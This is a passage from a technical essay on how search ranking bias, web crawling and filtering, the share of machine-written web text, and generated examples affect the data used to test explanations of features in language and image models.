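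A moderate bias in the ranking can fill most of the top results with stock refusals. Suppose the refusals' relevance scores follow a bell curve, and the stock phrase raises a document's score by a fixed amount. An increase of about 1.2 standard deviations is enough to put 45 stock refusals in the top 50. The table gives the share of stock refusals at different cut-offs, assuming that the results contain only refusals.

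| Refusals kept | Share with the phrase, shift of 1.2 | Share with the phrase, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Top 500 | 73% | 40% |
| Top 5,000 | 34% | 26% |
| All 10,000 | 20% | 20% |

The distortion is worst among the top results because a small scoring advantage makes a large difference at the high end of the distribution. Keeping more results reduces the distortion, but only slowly. A researcher who wants the true figure needs something like a random sample of all refusals.

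This check is circular if the mistake in the explanation also causes the stock refusals to rank so high. That is likely if the same model writes the explanation and expands the query. It mistook stock refusals for refusals in general, so it will probably write stock refusals as its example phrases, and the search system will look for documents that resemble them. If the high ranking instead comes from an unrelated quirk, the test is still misleading, but only by chance.

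### Where interpretability researchers have used search

Search is best documented in work on image models, where analysts need photos to build a concept vector. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which extends concept vectors to explain individual predictions, used photos downloaded from Google image search. The researchers reviewed the photos by hand and assembled contrasting sets to limit the bias of the search. The paper warns that a vector can pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, and recommends inspecting the photos carefully.

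Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, needed real photos of 41 concepts to compare with generated ones. For eight of the concepts, including "sphere" and "leopard print", they collected 100 photos each by hand through search engines, as earlier studies had done. These photos are the standard for judging the generated ones, so any narrowness in the search results becomes part of the standard. Choosing by hand probably reduces the problem, since a person can skip near-identical pictures, but it can't add photos that ranked too low for anyone to see.

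Researchers working on language models also use search to make tests harder to pass. The testing software Delphi can select contrasting passages by embedding search. Its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, calls these passages hard negatives. They don't activate the feature, but they are close in meaning to passages that do. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses a similar strategy to expose explanations that are too broad.

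In the stock phrase example, such a search would probably find refusals without the phrase. A scorer using the explanation "refusals" would wrongly expect the feature to be active on them, and this error would expose the mistake that the top 50 had hidden. The test works because the software looks for texts on which the feature is *inactive*, so the explanation's wording doesn't affect which ones it chooses.

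### Why machine-written text tends to rank higher

Search researchers have measured source bias especially closely. This is a search system's tendency to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. It can make a feature that responds to style look like one that responds to topic. For example, a feature that responds to the even, polite prose of chatbots may look like a feature for "medical advice" if the top-ranked medical advice is mostly machine-written.

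Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 datasets. Each dataset mixes human-written passages with versions that a language model rewrote to keep the same meaning. The researchers recorded who wrote the top five results for each query and gave the result at rank i the weight wᵢ = 1/log₂(1 + i), so that higher ranks count for more. Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, is

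Δ = (total weight of human results − total weight of machine results) / (total weight of all five)

Δ runs from −1, when all five results are machine-written, to +1, when all five are human-written. If human-written passages rank second and fourth and the other three are machine-written, Δ is −0.28.

The retrievers differ in how they learned to rank. Five trained mainly on relevance labels, especially those from MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. Another five are general-purpose embedding models with more varied training. The last three are unsupervised, meaning they learned from text without relevance labels. The table shows how many combinations of retriever and dataset had a negative Δ.

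| Retrievers | Combinations in which machine text ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Five trained on relevance labels | 70 of 70 |
| Five general-purpose embedding models | 29 of 70 |
| Three unsupervised retrievers | 16 of 42 |
| The same three after training on MS MARCO | 38 of 42 |

Among the retrievers trained on relevance labels, 61 of the 70 differences were statistically significant. The general-purpose models varied widely. GTE ranked machine text higher on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE ranked human text higher on 12, with a Δ of +0.642 on one of them. A researcher who uses an off-the-shelf embedding model therefore can't assume that it ranks either kind of text higher.

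The last two rows are the best evidence on the cause, because they compare the same underlying networks with and without training on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own passages, the value for the retriever Contriever fell from +0.280 to +0.012, and the value for SimCSE fell from +0.384 to −0.053. Huang and colleagues describe the shift towards machine text as consistent, which is true of the overall pattern, but the value moved the other way in eight of the 42 combinations. In all eight, machine text had already ranked higher, and the training reduced its advantage.

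Machine-written passages in these datasets are often shorter than the originals, and retrievers can be sensitive to length. To check whether length explained the ranking, the researchers had a language model lengthen the machine-written passages without changing their meaning. The retrievers trained on relevance labels still ranked them above the originals.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They mixed human and machine versions of the same passages and scored the search separately for each source. Their Relative Δ is the human score minus the machine score, as a percentage of the average of the two, so positive values again mean that human text did better. The printed formula divides by the sum, but the reported figures match division by the average.

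SciFact is a dataset for checking scientific claims. On its 300 test claims, Contriever without relevance training ranked the right human-written passage first for 27.7% of claims and its machine-written version first for 22.7%, which gives a Relative Δ of +19.9 for the top result. The public version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO ranked the human-written passage first for 24.0% and the machine-written version first for 31.0%, a Relative Δ of −25.5. A second dataset, NQ320K, showed a similar reversal, from +17.7 to −22.6.

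The other unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results. The unsupervised version of E5 had a value of −117.2 on SciFact but +51.0 on NQ320K. After training on MS MARCO, machine text did better at the top rank in seven of eight combinations of retriever and dataset. As in Huang and colleagues' data, the training sometimes weakened an existing slant. E5's value on SciFact, for example, went from −117.2 to −37.7.

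Training on human text does not always produce the bias. When Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on NQ320K's human-written passages, all four ranked human text higher. Contriever scored +96.4 after this training, but −49.7 when trained on machine-written versions of the same passages, meaning it then favored machine-written text. Training retrievers on web text may therefore strengthen the bias as more of that text comes from language models.

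### How relevance labels could teach a preference for style

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training data. A retriever learns by scoring passages that people marked as relevant (the positives) above other passages (the negatives). Under the usual training method, the best possible score has the form

s\*(q, d) = log [p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q)] + C(q)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of finding document d among the positives and the negatives for query q, and C(q) is the same for every document. Anything that is more common among the positives raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query. Suppose that, among passages with equally relevant content, 60% of the positives are fluent and 40% of the negatives are. Fluency then adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to a passage's score, and a lack of fluency takes away the same amount.

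This favours machine text only if the positives resemble it in style. Huang and colleagues checked two surface cues, perplexity and inverse document frequency. Perplexity measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict, so conventional prose has low perplexity. Inverse document frequency measures how rare a passage's words are. In MS MARCO, the positives had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differed from human ones in the same two ways.

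The researchers found the same pattern in the embeddings. They computed the average change in embedding from a negative passage to a positive one, and from a human-written passage to its machine-written version. The two changes pointed in more similar directions than chance would explain, so part of what a retriever learns as "relevant" overlaps with "machine-written".

Both remedies they tried reduced the bias. One changes the negatives used in training. If the negatives for a question are passages that people marked as relevant to other questions, the relevant passages and the negatives should be about equally fluent, so style carries little information. With these negatives alone, the average Δ was −0.023. Adding one hard negative per question from the general collection brought it to −0.097, and using only hard negatives brought it to −0.109. The retriever with the least bias was also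 less accurate at finding relevant passages.

The other remedy needs no retraining. It takes the average step from human to machine versions over 1,100 pairs of passages, scales it to length 1 to get a direction n, and removes that direction from every passage embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

On five datasets, this method left about 10% of the original bias in the retriever ANCE and between 48% and 67% in the other four retrievers trained on relevance labels. When a different language model had rewritten the passages, it still reduced the bias in 23 of 25 combinations. A researcher who collects probe data by embedding search could apply it with little extra work, but it would not correct a ranking that puts stock refusals first when people wrote all of them.

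### The disagreement about perplexity

Earlier work had proposed that retrievers rank machine text higher because it has lower perplexity, meaning it is easier to predict. To test this, Xion and Nejdl attached the word-predicting part of BERT to each retriever's network and measured perplexity from the retriever's own internal representations. For each query, they took the human and machine versions of the right passage and checked whether the one with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score.

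If perplexity drove the ranking, the two should agree much more than half the time. They agreed at close to the 50% expected by chance, and often less. The rate was 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl conclude that perplexity does not explain the bias.

Huang and colleagues, who measured perplexity with Llama 3 8B, did find that passages with lower perplexity tended to get higher scores. But across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlations ranged only from −0.021 to −0.033. Even the strongest accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and with so many pairs almost any correlation would be statistically significant.

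The two results are compatible, because perplexity can correlate weakly with relevance scores across millions of different passages and still be useless for predicting which of two versions of one passage will rank higher. Xion and Nejdl's test may also have a weakness, because training could have changed the retriever's network so much that BERT's word-predicting part no longer gives a sensible perplexity. Huang and colleagues treat perplexity as one of many surface cues, and they call relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias rather than its only cause. Both papers give much stronger evidence for the effect of relevance training than for any particular cue.

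Filtering the results by perplexity is therefore unlikely to remove the bias from a test of an explanation. Comparing several retrievers, including one without relevance training, is safer.

### Short, early and literal matches

Source bias is one of several biases in ranking. Xion and Nejdl cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that dense retrievers often rank passages by surface cues, such as length and the position of the query's terms, rather than by relevance. Fayyaz and colleagues call these "short, early, and literal biases" in their title. Xion and Nejdl also cite a study by Cao in which retrievers ranked some writing styles, such as formal text, above others.

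A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" probably has an advantage in the ranking, because it is short and formal and usually opens the response. A refusal in the last line of a long, friendly letter has none of these traits.

Literal matching can also fill the results with texts *about* a concept instead of examples of it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for looping responses using embedding search without expansion, one of the top results was a passage about a model's context memory becoming corrupted. Similarly, a search for "text that declines a request" might return advice on turning down a wedding invitation. Such results would make a wrong explanation look right if the feature responds to the topic of refusing, and a correct explanation look wrong if it responds to the act.

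Keyword and embedding searches with expansion have trouble finding texts by some features of their form. For a query about prompts that contain emojis, Jiang and colleagues' embedding search with expansion had an average precision of 0.066, where 1 means that every matching document ranks above all the others. Their own method scored 0.480. For requests for jokes, the embedding search did better, scoring 0.860 to their method's 0.443. How reliably a search system finds test examples therefore depends on the concept, so good results for one explanation are a poor guide to results for another.

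### Stereotypes in image search

Image search has well-known biases, which matter for concept vectors because the vectors are computed from the photos. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, compared the people shown in search results for various jobs with US employment figures. Women were underrepresented overall, and the results somewhat exaggerated the stereotypes for individual jobs. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but held 27% of such jobs. People also rated results as better when they matched the stereotype, which suggests that tuning search rankings to please users may reinforce the stereotypes.

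Google has changed its rankings since then, so the exact figures are out of date. But a later and much larger audit, *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024), found that gender bias in online images persisted. It examined 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Gender associations were consistently stronger in the images than in text from the same sites.

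An analyst who builds a concept vector for "chief executive" from such photos may get a vector that partly represents men. If the analyst then reports that a hiring model relies on the concept "chief executive", the finding may be about gender instead. Testing the vector on more photos from the same search would not reveal this. Neither audit tested concept vectors, so how far the stereotypes carry over to them is unknown. It probably depends on the concept, since skewed photos are an obvious danger for "nurse" but much less so for "striped".

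Source bias affects images too. Xion and Nejdl cite Xu and colleagues, who found that systems that search for images from a text description rank AI-generated images higher. A researcher who searches the web for "real" photos may therefore get a disproportionate number of generated ones.

### Does ranking bias reach interpretability scores?

No study appears to have measured whether ranking bias affects an explanation's score. The evidence shows that search systems rank some kinds of text and images higher than others, and that explanations and their scores change with the probe data. It is reasonable to infer that ranking bias changes scores in practice, but the effect could be anything from negligible to serious.

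The measured source bias is fairly small. Across the 70 combinations for retrievers trained on relevance labels, the average Δ is about −0.10, so machine-written passages get roughly 55% of the weight in the top five and human ones 45%. The largest bias, −0.340, corresponds to 67% and 33%. If a feature is active on exactly the machine-written half of a collection, an explanation that is right half the time would seem right 55% of the time on average. This increase of 5 percentage points is much smaller than the jump from 20% to 90% in the stock-phrase example.

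Source bias also fades further down the ranking. In Xion and Nejdl's results, Contriever trained on MS MARCO had a Relative Δ on SciFact of −25.5 for the top result but only −5.5 for the top five. A test that uses 50 passages might well include both versions of each passage.

On the other hand, most queries in these datasets have only one or two relevant passages. A concept like refusal may have thousands for only 50 places, and then a small advantage in score can have a large effect on which passages are included. The existing figures are not enough to determine which consideration matters more.

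An experiment could settle this, mostly with existing materials. The researcher would take one of the collections with human and machine versions of each passage, run all of it through a subject model, and have people label which passages are instances of each concept. For each feature, the researcher would write one explanation that fits and one that is plausible but wrong, such as "refusals" for a feature that responds to a stock phrase. The labels would let the researcher calculate the true success rate of every explanation.

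The researcher would search with each explanation using three versions of Contriever: one without relevance training, one trained on MS MARCO, and one trained on MS MARCO with the correction that removes the machine-text direction. The researcher would then score each explanation on the top 50 results and compare the score with the true rate. Because the features, explanations and scorer stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the ranking. Repeating the search with and without query expansion by the model that wrote the explanation would show how much that model's own guesses add.

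The labels are essential because MS MARCO training also makes Contriever a better search system. In Huang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy score on MS MARCO rose from 0.504 to 0.676. A better search system returns more genuine examples, which would legitimately raise the scores of correct explanations, so the researcher should compare scores only on the genuine examples.

Source bias is helping wrong explanations pass if they gain more from search than correct ones do and lose that gain when the correction is applied. If both gain equally, search makes the test easier but not circular.

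## Where web examples come from

A search system can only choose from a collection that other people have already filtered. Interpretability researchers often take web text from collections made to train language models, such as C4 and the Pile, whose builders discarded most of the text they started with. If they discarded every publisher's rejection letter, no search will find one, and an explanation that wrongly excludes these letters will pass its test.

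### From a web page to a test passage

A page on a small housing forum might show a tenant asking to keep a dog and the landlord replying "No." This reply refuses without apologizing, so it would expose a feature labeled "refusal" that actually responds to apologies. But the page has to get through several steps before anyone can use it.

The first is crawling. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive supplies much of this text, fetches only some of the pages whose addresses it has. It decides which sites to visit, and how deeply, using harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that can be reached from many others in a few links. A small forum with few links pointing to it could easily be missed. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated a crawl limited to 10% of the available pages. Visiting sites in order of centrality covered 223 top-level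 domains (endings such as .com or .uk), compared with 422 for a random order. Ostendorff also estimates that one real crawl in early 2024 skipped about 58 million pages that would have passed a particular quality filter and whose addresses Common Crawl already had. News publishers and scholarly repositories were most affected. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are like its fetched ones.

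Next, software extracts the main text from the page's code. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same raw pages through three popular extractors, then filtered each version and removed duplicates in the same way. Of the pages left in at least one version, only 39% were left in more than one. One extractor, jusText, generally deletes tables and looks for full English sentences, so it would probably drop the landlord's "No." The other two keep tables but sometimes merge columns or lose the contents of cells. Models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard language tests, which may be why the choice of extractor has received little attention.

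Simple rules then remove most of the text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested several filters on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. On its own, an English-language filter left 28.2% of the text, a filter against repetition left 45.3%, and a filter that requires at least two common English words, such as "the", left 50.4%. Combined with similar rules, these filters left 13%. Removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier, as the builders of the DCLM-Baseline collection did, left 2.1%. Mohri and colleagues found that, with enough computation, the unfiltered text trained the best model. If developers filter less as a result, today's filtered collections will resemble the training data of future models less closely.

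Removing duplicates also discards information about how common a text is. If 5,000 sites carry the same page of polite canned replies, the collection may keep one copy. This suits a test meant to cover many kinds of refusal, but not one meant to show how often an explanation is right in real use, where stock sentences appear constantly. But keeping the copies and counting them separately makes a test look more powerful than it is, because a thousand passages from 50 templates are closer to 50 observations than to 1,000. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model has trained on its test questions, counts near-identical items as one for this reason.

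Finally, an index makes the collection searchable, often after software has split the documents into passages. If a tenant's question and the landlord's "No." end up in different passages, the reply is hard to recognise as a refusal.

Researchers can later check some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | Record that can survive | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The raw page, its address and date; counts of known and fetched addresses for each site | The contents of pages never fetched |
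| Text extraction | An ID that leads back to the raw page | Any sign in the text that a table or reply is missing |
| Language and other rules | The rules, which anyone can rerun on the raw crawl | The rejected pages, unless someone does rerun them |
| Quality filter | The classifier, and sometimes the scores of kept pages | The rejected pages and their scores |
| Duplicate removal | A group number for near-identical pages, if the builders keep it | How often each text occurred, if they do not |
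| Indexing | The passage's position in its document | The surrounding text, if the index stores only passages |

### What quality filters keep

A quality filter is usually a small classifier. Its builders collect a reference set of good documents and train the classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. They then score the whole crawl and keep the pages with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score that an ideal classifier gives document x as

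s(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of drawing x from the reference set and from the ordinary web. As with a retriever trained on relevance labels, only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose question-and-answer pages make up 5% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while news reports make up 20% and 10%. The question-and-answer pages score 0.83 and the news reports 0.67, even though the reference set contains four times as much news.

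Language models often write part of the reference set. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), DCLM's reference set consists of synthetic instruction data and top-voted answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. In *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes an IBM dataset, one classifier was trained on 200,000 good examples. A language model wrote 190,000 of them, and the other 10,000 were web pages that a related model had rated highly. A language model may therefore have influenced which passages end up in a test, even if people wrote all of those passages.

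It is unclear how far this skews a collection towards chatbot prose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters in the study scored the rewritten versions higher on average. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter that scores educational value from 0 to 5, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas in a further test. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted. But every rewritten document was both machine-written and encyclopaedic, so the experiment cannot show which of the two raised the scores.

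Nait Saada and colleagues also found that some of their models trained on heavily filtered text were worse at predicting the reference documents than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter favours whatever is unusual for the web, which can leave out much of what is typical of the reference set. So filtering with a machine-written reference set may not fill a collection with similar text.

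Filters also inherit mistakes from the models that train them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a Llama model's scores. When students scored 100 documents using the same instructions, they scored them 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. These were documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Whether a filter removes a page depends partly on who wrote it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Language also affects scores, but the direction varies between classifiers. In Ostendorff's data, DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while one of Nvidia's classifiers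 scored English sites higher.

Nobody appears to have measured how often filters remove the examples that would show an explanation is wrong, such as slangy refusals when a feature is active only on formal ones. Measuring this would take some work because, as Ostendorff notes, the builders of these collections typically don't publish the low-quality pages or the full range of scores.

### How much of the web is machine-written

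The best estimate of how much web content is machine text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains in 71 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026. They counted a page as machine text if a language model had written or edited it. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which 58% of the crawler's captures had.

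Detectors of machine text make many mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not a good estimate. With a single detector, the usual correction is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where sensitivity is the share of machine text that the detector catches. Suppose a detector flags 20.8% of pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages and catches 72.5% of machine pages. The corrected share is 0.163 / 0.680, or 24%. These error rates are close to those of the study's main detector on English pages, though the 20.8% is made up.

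Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors. The detectors' error rates could vary with language, and their false positive rates could also vary with page length and the kind of site. They measured false positives on snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little machine-written text, and sensitivity on text of known origin. They then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in each snapshot.

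By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained machine text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It varied a great deal between kinds of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with machine text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
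| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

Centrality here means PageRank, which scores a site by how many sites link to it and how important those sites are. The most central group consists of a few hundred domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the least central group includes sites for hair salons and dog walkers, and personal pages. With language, page length and type of domain held equal, the shares are 11.1% and 26.7%, so these factors don't explain the difference.

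The overall figure is probably less certain than its narrow interval suggests. A change in the detectors' sensitivity since 2022 would look the same in the data as a change in the amount of machine text, and the model assumes that any change in sensitivity was modest. The non-English figure is the weakest because the only detector used on those pages caught just 36% of machine text in a test set made with 2023-era models. The crawl also misses anything behind a login, and the study does not cover short posts on social media.

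### Two kinds of ranking, two kinds of sample

A search engine that favours well-linked sites will tend to return a smaller share of machine-written text than the web as a whole contains. An embedding search may return a larger share, since retrievers trained on relevance labels tend to rank machine-written text higher.

By a rough calculation, taking pages only from the most central sites would lower the share of machine text from 24% to 11.6%. If an embedding search prefers machine text by 55 to 45, the average for retrievers trained on relevance labels, the ratio of machine to human text becomes 24 × 55 to 76 × 45, and the machine share rises to 28%. With the strongest preference on record, 67 to 33, it would be 39%. Two researchers who enter the same query could therefore get samples in which the share of machine text differs by a factor of two or three. No one has tested this directly,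 and commercial search engines use many signals besides links.

If a feature responds to chatbot prose but its explanation is "medical advice", the explanation should score higher on the embedding search results than on pages from central sites. A large gap between the two scores would therefore be a warning sign that the explanation is wrong.

### Why the study left out a third detector

Visokay and colleagues' choice of detectors is a good example of how to check whether two judges are independent. Their main detector was an open model from the company Pangram. The second, Binoculars, instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and was not trained on labelled examples. The statistical model assumes that, within human text and within machine text, one detector's mistakes don't help predict the other's.

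The researchers checked the assumption that the two detectors make mistakes independently. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. On machine-written text, their misses were moderately correlated, at 0.27 in the largest comparison.

The researchers left Pangram 4, a stronger commercial detector, out of their statistical model because its misses overlapped with those of Pangram's open model. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open model missed but only 4% of those it caught, and the correlation between their misses was 0.43. The two detectors may share training data, since both come from Pangram. Counting Pangram 4 as another independent reading would have made the estimate look more certain without adding much evidence.

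They still used Pangram 4 to check for false positives. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged, which supports treating those 1,593 flags as mistakes. Although the two detectors tend to miss the same machine-written texts, their false positives don't overlap, so one can help identify the other's.

An independent detector is of little use if it can't tell machine-written text from human-written text. In the fitted model, the Binoculars detector flagged machine-written and human-written web pages at nearly the same rate, so the estimate relies mostly on the open Pangram model and the measurements of its errors.

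### What provenance audits can recover

The contents of a crawl also depend on what site owners allow. Most sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that particular crawlers should not fetch. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 domains behind three large training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of C4's text from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% to more than 5%. Among C4's largest and best-maintained sources, it reached 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. News sites changed fastest, with nearly 45% of news text from the largest sources off limits, up from 3% a year earlier.

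New crawls that respect these files will contain less news, fewer forums, and relatively more pages from companies and shops. They may also contain more machine-generated text, which is less common on well-linked sites such as national news outlets. Older collections can have too little chatbot text for some tests. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, before chatbots were in wide use, so it is a poor place to test an explanation about how chatbots refuse requests.

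A newer audit, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), examined DataComp's CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The researchers read the robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most images in a sample. By their count, these files fully barred OpenAI's crawler from 48% of the images they could check, and Common Crawl's from 28%. The 2024 audit covered different sites, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend.

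The researchers also searched 4.8 million of the images for copyright notices in three places:

| Where they searched | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 |
| Text visible in the image | 4,307 |
| The image file's metadata | 108,951 |
| Any of the three | 123,096 |

The first three numbers add up to only 747 more than the last, so the searches flagged almost entirely different images. Searching only the captions would have found less than 9% of the total. Watermarks were harder to find automatically. About 11% of a hand-checked sample had one, but a detector that found 96% of watermarks on a standard test set found only 52% of these. An audit that finds nothing using one method is therefore weak evidence that what it looked for is absent.

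For interpretability, the more serious gap is that CommonPool gives the address of each image file but not of the page where it appeared, and many of the files are stored on general hosting services. An analyst who builds a concept vector for "striped" from these images often can't tell whether one came from a zoo's website or a gallery of generated art. The collection also doesn't include the images, so each user has to download them. Nearly a quarter of the links in the audited sample no longer worked, and a site owner can put a different image at the same address, so two teams that use the same list a year apart may test on different images.

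### When overlap with training data matters

Overlap between the probe data and the subject model's training data is often good. If an explanation is meant to describe what a feature does on the kind of text the model learned from, that text is the target distribution. But an auditor usually cares more about how people use the model, and Longpre and colleagues found that much web training data is a poor match for what people ask chatbots to do.

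Overlap with the training data of the explainer or the scorer is more dangerous, because it can let them recall an answer instead of working it out. Visokay and colleagues found, for example, that the open Pangram model had trained on part of a collection called EditLens and scored almost perfectly on the rest. Its measured sensitivity on fully machine-written English text was 0.899 with those results and 0.725 without them. In the example above, using the higher figure would have reduced the estimated share of machine text from 24% to 19%. The same test set can still be fair for a system that did not train on it, so the researchers used EditLens to test Binoculars.

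Quality filters can increase this kind of overlap. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, describes mixing 35 questions and their answers from three well-known AI tests with 99,965 web documents. DCLM's classifier ranked every question from two of the tests, MMLU and GSM8K, in the top 5%. If such questions are already on the web, keeping only the top 5% of documents makes them about 20 times as common in the training data. This may help explain why 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of the language model OLMo 2, which used DCLM's filter, compared with only 1% for its predecessor.

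It is less clear how much the models gained. OLMo 2 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate on the matching questions than on the others, but models trained on other data showed similar gaps. The matching questions may be easier, or the other models may have seen them too.

In a test of explanations, a scorer that trained on the housing forum gains little from having read the landlord's reply, because an ordinary web page doesn't show how active a feature is on it. The scorer gains much more if its training data included the concept labels for the test passages or the feature's published activations. It might also remember a well-known page well enough to fill in what a 32-token extract leaves out.

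No one can certify that probe data is free of overlap for every future scorer. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one. Some kinds arise in a particular run, so the people who publish the score are the ones who can disclose them. The paper's categories are hard to apply, however. Two outside coders who used them to classify documents agreed only slightly better than chance. To test for overlap properly, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* recommends recording whether each item was in the training data, when in training the model saw it, and which other items nearly duplicate it.

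Outsiders without these records can use pages published after the scorer's training ended. The scorer cannot have memorised these pages unless they repeat older text. But recent pages are more likely than older ones to contain text written by models, possibly including the scorer itself.

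## Examples written or drawn by a model

A researcher can ask a language model to write fifty curt refusals, or an image generator to draw fifty zebras, instead of searching a web collection that may have left such examples out. Crawlers, filters and search rankings then don't affect which examples the researcher gets. But every example reflects how one model represents the concept, and the prompt is usually the explanation being tested.

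### From an explanation to a set of pictures

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) automates this test for neurons in image classifiers. It puts an explanation, such as "submarine", into a prompt, from which an image generator (mostly Stable Diffusion XL) draws about 50 images. The classifier processes these images and a control set of ordinary photos, usually a balanced selection from the classes it learned to recognise. *CoSy* then compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

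Their main score is the AUC, short for the area under a curve that statisticians use to judge classifiers. To calculate it, they pair every generated image with every control photo and count how often the generated image activates the neuron more:

AUC = (pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation) / (number of generated images × number of control photos)

For example, a neuron might have activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three generated images, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four control photos. If each generated image is paired with each photo, the generated image has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Ideally a correct explanation scores close to 1, and an irrelevant one scores about 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so Kopf and colleagues also report how far apart the two averages are, in standard deviations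 of the control activations.

One test of the method used neurons whose meaning was already known. Each output neuron of a classifier stands for one class, such as "coffee mug", so the class name is the right explanation. Across four classifiers, with 50 neurons from each, the right names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. This also eases the worry that these neurons are more active on anything that looks computer-generated. The images for the random names were generated too, so the random names would then have scored above 0.5.

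A random name is an easy mistake to catch. An explainer that looks at photos of golden retrievers is unlikely to write "submarine" but could well name another breed, such as "pembroke", a kind of corgi used as an example in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024). If the control photos show only animals other than dogs, both breed names may score well for the same neuron. Hoang and colleagues therefore generate the controls as well. A language model lists other members of the same category and writes captions for them, and an image generator makes pictures from the captions. A neuron explained as "golden retriever" then has to be more active on golden retrievers than on pembrokes.

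Alternatives listed by a language model make the test harder only if they include the right ones. For "refusal", the model might suggest "acceptance" and "complaint" but not an apology for being late, the example that would expose a feature that responds to apologies.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because an explanation may be wrong or just hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues found that the labelling method MILAN did little better than chance in the upper layers of six classifiers, with average AUCs of 0.65 or less. MILAN often produced explanations like "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. The researchers reply that an explanation should be understandable. That is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", which could be exactly what a neuron detects.

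The ranking of the two better labelling methods also depended on the score. INVERT had the higher AUC on four of the six classifiers, but CLIP-Dissect had the larger difference in average activation on five. INVERT chooses its labels by maximising AUC on real photos, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may give it an advantage when AUC is also used to score the labels.

### Testing on generated and ordinary text together

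The clarity score of Puri and colleagues, which compares passages written to match a description with ordinary text, applies the same idea to language models. GPT-4o mini wrote the passages in most of their experiments, and the formula is

clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

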